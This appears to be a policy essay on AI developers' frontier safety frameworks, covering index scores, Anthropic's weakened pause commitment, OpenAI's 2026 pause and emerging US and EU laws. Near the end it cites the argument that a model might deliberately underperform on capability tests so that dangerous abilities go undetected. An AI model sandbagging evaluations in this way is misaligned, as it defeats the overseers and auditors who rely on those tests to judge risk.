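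Stelling and colleagues explain that they give credit for explicit commitments. Meta's framework describes in some detail how a catastrophe might come about, and it promises more monitoring after release. Google DeepMind's relies on discretionary phrases, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stein-Perlman had no category for the text of a framework. On his weights, nearly half of Google DeepMind's lead over Meta came from testing its models and about a quarter from safety research, and SaferAI gives no credit for either. In mid-2025, then, Meta had promised about as much as Google DeepMind but had shown much less evidence of doing what it promised.

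FLI's grades fit this explanation. In July 2025, its reviewers gave Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI the same D+ for their frameworks. SaferAI's scores for the three were within four points of one another. Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta and xAI in FLI's other domains.

That match isn't independent confirmation, though, because the four indicators in FLI's Safety Frameworks domain are SaferAI's four dimensions, and SaferAI also supplied the underlying evidence for the 2026 edition. FLI's own reviewers do the grading, so they can disagree with SaferAI about how good a provision is. But if SaferAI overlooked or misread a passage, the same error could easily reach FLI's panel. FLI also uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in its Existential Safety domain, adding newer work and companies that Stein-Perlman didn't cover.

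The overlap affects one of FLI's six domains and part of another, so most of the overall grade rests on other evidence. But SaferAI's and FLI's marks for the frameworks themselves are closer to being based on one shared reading of the documents than on two independent ones.

### Objections to the index

FLI depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. It concedes that it can't verify their claims and must assume official reports are truthful. For example, it can't see how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft, so it looks at how the company assesses that risk. FLI says it chose indicators on which public evidence distinguishes the companies, and that it uses its survey to fill gaps. The survey helps only with companies that reply, which in 2026 were five of the nine (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai). *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) reported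 that Meta was the only American company not to answer the previous survey. In the next edition Meta answered and xAI didn't, and the two moved in opposite directions in the ranking. There were other reasons for both changes, including a new framework at Meta and reports that people had used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of minors, but an outsider can't separate better conduct from better disclosure.

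Two of the Information Sharing indicators are also hard to defend as measures of safety. One records whether a company answered FLI's survey, and the other whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, for which FLI recruited signatories. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, these two would make up only about 3% of the overall grade. FLI would still do better to drop the second, because a company could disagree with FLI's campaign and have excellent safety practices.

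Mistral, which came last in 2026, objected to the index's whole approach, telling Axios that it penalizes open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so its business customers can run and modify the models and add whatever safety controls they need. It argued that openness is a check on a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. The objection that the index penalizes open models is partly fair for an indicator such as protecting safeguards from later modification, which is much harder once anyone can download the model. But it doesn't explain Mistral's F for frameworks, because a company that publishes its weights can still write down which risks it would refuse to take.

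FLI lets its reviewers decide which indicators matter most because they are the experts, and it admits that this can make grading less consistent. It publishes excerpts from their reasoning but keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C means that all the reviewers thought a company mediocre or that half thought it good and half thought it terrible. SaferAI, by contrast, publishes its reasoning for every score. FLI's panel also gained a member in 2026, which is another reason to ignore small changes between editions.

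Another concern is that FLI chose the panel. As Axios pointed out, FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and its reviewers include prominent people who share its concerns, such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that advocates AI regulation. FLI replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it acknowledges that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments. But reviewers without conflicts of interest can still share the same views. Campos's 2023 proposal for an expert panel also called for a representative spread of views, and FLI has not shown that its panel has one.

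A panel of worried people will probably grade every company more harshly, so this objection applies most to the absolute grades, especially to treating a C as proof that a company is far from adequate. It applies less to the ranking of the companies, which is mostly the same in AI Lab Watch and SaferAI, although people with similar worries produced those scorecards too. It barely affects facts that anyone can check by reading a company's framework, such as the lack of an audit mechanism in Google DeepMind's.

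## Do the low scores show that law should set minimum contents?

A low score can show that a framework leaves something out, but it takes several more steps to conclude that a law should put it in. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Frameworks lack elements that a company needs to manage catastrophic risk.
2. Companies will not add those elements, and keep them, unless someone makes them.
3. A law can describe the elements precisely enough for outsiders to check compliance.
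4. Such a law would reduce risk more than a transparency duty, which makes companies publish a framework and follow it but leaves its strictness largely to them.

Someone could accept the first two steps and still oppose the law. A rule that nobody can check produces mostly paperwork, and a transparency duty is easier to write and obey than a rule setting minimum contents.

### Who has called for a law

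The groups behind the scores don't make this argument very directly. Campos came closest in 2023, when he wanted the law to require sufficient measures. SaferAI's later paper doesn't prescribe a law. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't judge current practices well without "more specific, binding commitments or independent oversight". They also suggest that regulators could use the scores to find gaps that need more regulation, and that campaigners could use them where voluntary adoption stays low.

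In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to make its thresholds "externally enforceable" and to promise to tell the authorities when a model crosses one. It also said that some people now want external verification in place of companies' own assurances. Axios quoted the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", but he also told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. If so, that is some support for keeping the frameworks voluntary, though his only evidence was that more companies had answered the survey.

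### Do the missing elements matter?

The scorecards support the first step well, since they show that companies leave out a risk tolerance, a search for unknown risks and independent audits. It is less obvious whether a company needs these things.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that policies that look frustratingly vague to outsiders can have a huge effect inside a company. His best example is protecting models against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers had to build new filters, engineers had to run them efficiently in the product, and other staff had to deal with annoyed customers and requests for exemptions. He believes Anthropic would not have managed this without something very much like its RSP, which SaferAI scored at 34%.

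A framework can reduce risk while missing much of what SaferAI looks for. But without a risk tolerance, the company can't show others that the remaining risk is acceptable. The first step of the argument is therefore easiest to defend as a claim about accountability.

### Do companies keep their promises to pause?

The best evidence for the second step is what happened to pause commitments, above all Anthropic's. In May 2025 Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had adequate safeguards. It wrote that if a model in training reached the level that required stronger security, "we will pause training until we have implemented" that security. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic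 writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic had already weakened the promise before that. In 2023 it had also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that Anthropic later dropped this commitment. According to Williams and Freund, the company also widened its emergency exception in the second version, so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

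Under version 3, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It doesn't promise a delay in the situation that prompted the change, a close race with at least one careless rival. In that situation it promises public risk reports, its existing level of protection, and an effort to match any better safeguard that a rival has adopted at similar cost. By July 2026 Anthropic had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but SaferAI gives little credit for that sort of wording.

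Anthropic's main reason is METR's old worry that careless companies will set the pace if careful ones stop alone. It also says that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards. It had also found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A larger laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish.

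*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives another reason. Anthropic's leaders thought its models could well cross the next thresholds within two years, and admitting that a model had crossed one would have meant a very costly pause. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models weren't that capable, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He took this as a reason to drop the commitment, but it is at least as good a reason to have someone outside the company assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

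Opinion on the change is divided. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund were negative at first but warmed to the change, because they thought an honest statement was better than a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Both reactions support the second step, since even Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would have kept the old promise when it mattered.

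Other companies have made similar exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. The Future of Life Institute says Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies cite competitors' actions.

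There is also evidence on the other side. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI had just had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and suspected that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the "Critical" rating, which triggered stronger safeguards.

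So a company can slow down without a law and without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI chose when to stop and set the conditions for resuming, and it acted after an incident. It also said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework.

Companies also add to their frameworks. Anthropic now publishes its overall assessment of risk every three to six months, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request outside review. It isn't clear how much of this is unprompted, because the Future of Life Institute observes that five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and EU. Overall, companies have been more willing to add promises to report than to keep promises to stop. The second step looks right for the elements that demand a lot of companies, but doubtful for those that demand little.

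### What the laws require so far

Lawmakers have already tried two approaches. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. These developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which sets criteria for their frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. This table compares what the safety groups want with the Code's safety and security chapter and SB 53.

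| What the groups want | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A stated risk tolerance | Measurable criteria for acceptable risk, which the company chooses | A description of the company's capability thresholds |
| A search for unknown risks | A structured search beyond four named risks, and open-ended testing | No explicit duty |
| A named decision-maker | Clear responsibilities for risk across the company | A description of internal governance |
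| Independent audit | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | A description of how the company uses outside assessors |
| Pause conditions | The company may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable | No duty to pause |

New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits begin in 2028.

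The EU Code comes closest to mandating minimum contents, though a company can comply without stating a probability of catastrophe. California's law mostly requires transparency. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A commitment as vague as "we may consider pausing" is hard to violate.

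### Could anyone check compliance?

An inspector can check whether a company has named the person who decides on a release, hired an auditor or published its reasons for going ahead more easily than whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic has a threshold for models that dramatically speed up AI research, and it revised the definition in February, April and July 2026. In July it decided that a model doesn't cross the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A regulator with the same threshold in a statute would have had the same trouble and could not have rewritten it three times in five months.

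A law could avoid some of this by requiring the company to argue that its model is safe and having a third party judge the argument. Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. This would be considerably more demanding than a list of required contents, because the third party would need the expertise and authority to reject an inadequate argument.

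### Would minimum contents do more than transparency?

This step has the least evidence. The American laws are very new, and the audits in Illinois are more than a year away, so both sides base their arguments on what voluntary policies have done.

Karnofsky thinks much of a framework's effect comes from publicity. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he argues that a publicly declared goal puts pressure on staff even without a threat to halt training, and that outsiders can compare companies' risk reports and push the worse ones to improve. But his jailbreak example also supports specific requirements, since Anthropic had committed to meeting a definite standard before release. He found that such targets worked when they were ambitious but achievable. The security standards for the next level were neither close to achievable nor clearly defined, and he thought they distorted the company's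 planning. A legal minimum based on the best provisions that companies already have would probably be both ambitious and achievable. Karnofsky also observes that it is much easier to require by law what companies already do.

The argument about rivals is stronger, but it supports only some kinds of minimum content. If companies won't stop because their competitors won't, a rule that binds all of them removes that excuse, at least within the countries that adopt it. A rule that only required every framework to state its pause conditions would not remove it, since Anthropic's version 3 already states them quite clearly, and they depend on competitors. To change the outcome, the law would have to specify the conditions themselves, which are the hardest elements to define and check. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should push harder for strong regulation. Karnofsky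 accepts that "We can't leave this up to the companies".

### Objections to a legal minimum

**It may lock in immature methods.** Karnofsky now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he had supposed, and Williams and Freund warn the industry against settling too early on one approach. They were discussing company policies, but the point applies more strongly to laws, which are slower to change. To meet its own security standard, for example, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, notably limits on how much data can leave its network, and Karnofsky worries that it neglected duller improvements that would have helped against more threats. A law can reduce the problem by requiring, say, a search for unknown risks without prescribing the method, but it would then be harder to tell a serious search from a token one.

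**Companies that face fines may promise less.** Some already seem to separate their legal duties from their more ambitious commitments. Anthropic handles legal requirements that go beyond its RSP in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the California law and the EU Code in May, while its older framework still contains practices that go beyond the law. If fines attach only to the compliance documents, companies can put their most ambitious promises in documents that nobody can enforce. This objection is stronger against a transparency duty than against a legal minimum. A company that is liable only for what it chooses to write is safest writing little, and a legal minimum limits how little it can write.

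**Companies may do no more than the legal minimum.** In 2023, Campos had a version of this worry about weak first laws. OpenAI's practices that exceed the law's requirements, and its pause in August, suggest that this hasn't happened yet. But both date from the first months of these laws, and companies may do less once they know what regulators will accept.

**Mistral came last despite EU law.** The Future of Life Institute calls this "European dissonance". The result looks bad for the idea that regulation produces good frameworks, but Mistral could comply with the Code and still fail the index. The Code requires signatories, including Mistral, to supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, while companies lose marks on the index for not publishing one. The institute also stopped collecting evidence in early June 2026, when legal deadlines were still approaching. The result does show that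 a law on contents must also require publication if outsiders are to judge whether it works.

**Better frameworks might still not make AI safe.** Collman and colleagues, who speak for themselves and not for MIRI as a whole, raise this opposite objection. They reviewed five frameworks, mostly from early 2025, and, like Campos, complained about unlisted risks. For example, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't understand the risk well enough, yet it promised a compelling case that it was overlooking no substantial threat.

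They also argue that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't show that it lacks one, because better prompting or further training might bring out an ability the test missed, or the model might deliberately underperform. A company could therefore fill in every section of a mandatory framework, pass an audit of its procedures and still release a catastrophically dangerous model.

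Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate total risk in numbers and to halt when it exceeds the benefits, so theirs isn't quite an argument against minimum contents. They expect an honest estimate to show that continued scaling is reckless, so in their view a law that obtained one would lead to a stop. But they give no estimate of their own, and largely treat it as evident that superintelligence built with current understanding would most likely end in disaster. Readers who doubt that can still accept their point about tests, which limits what any audit based on those tests could prove.
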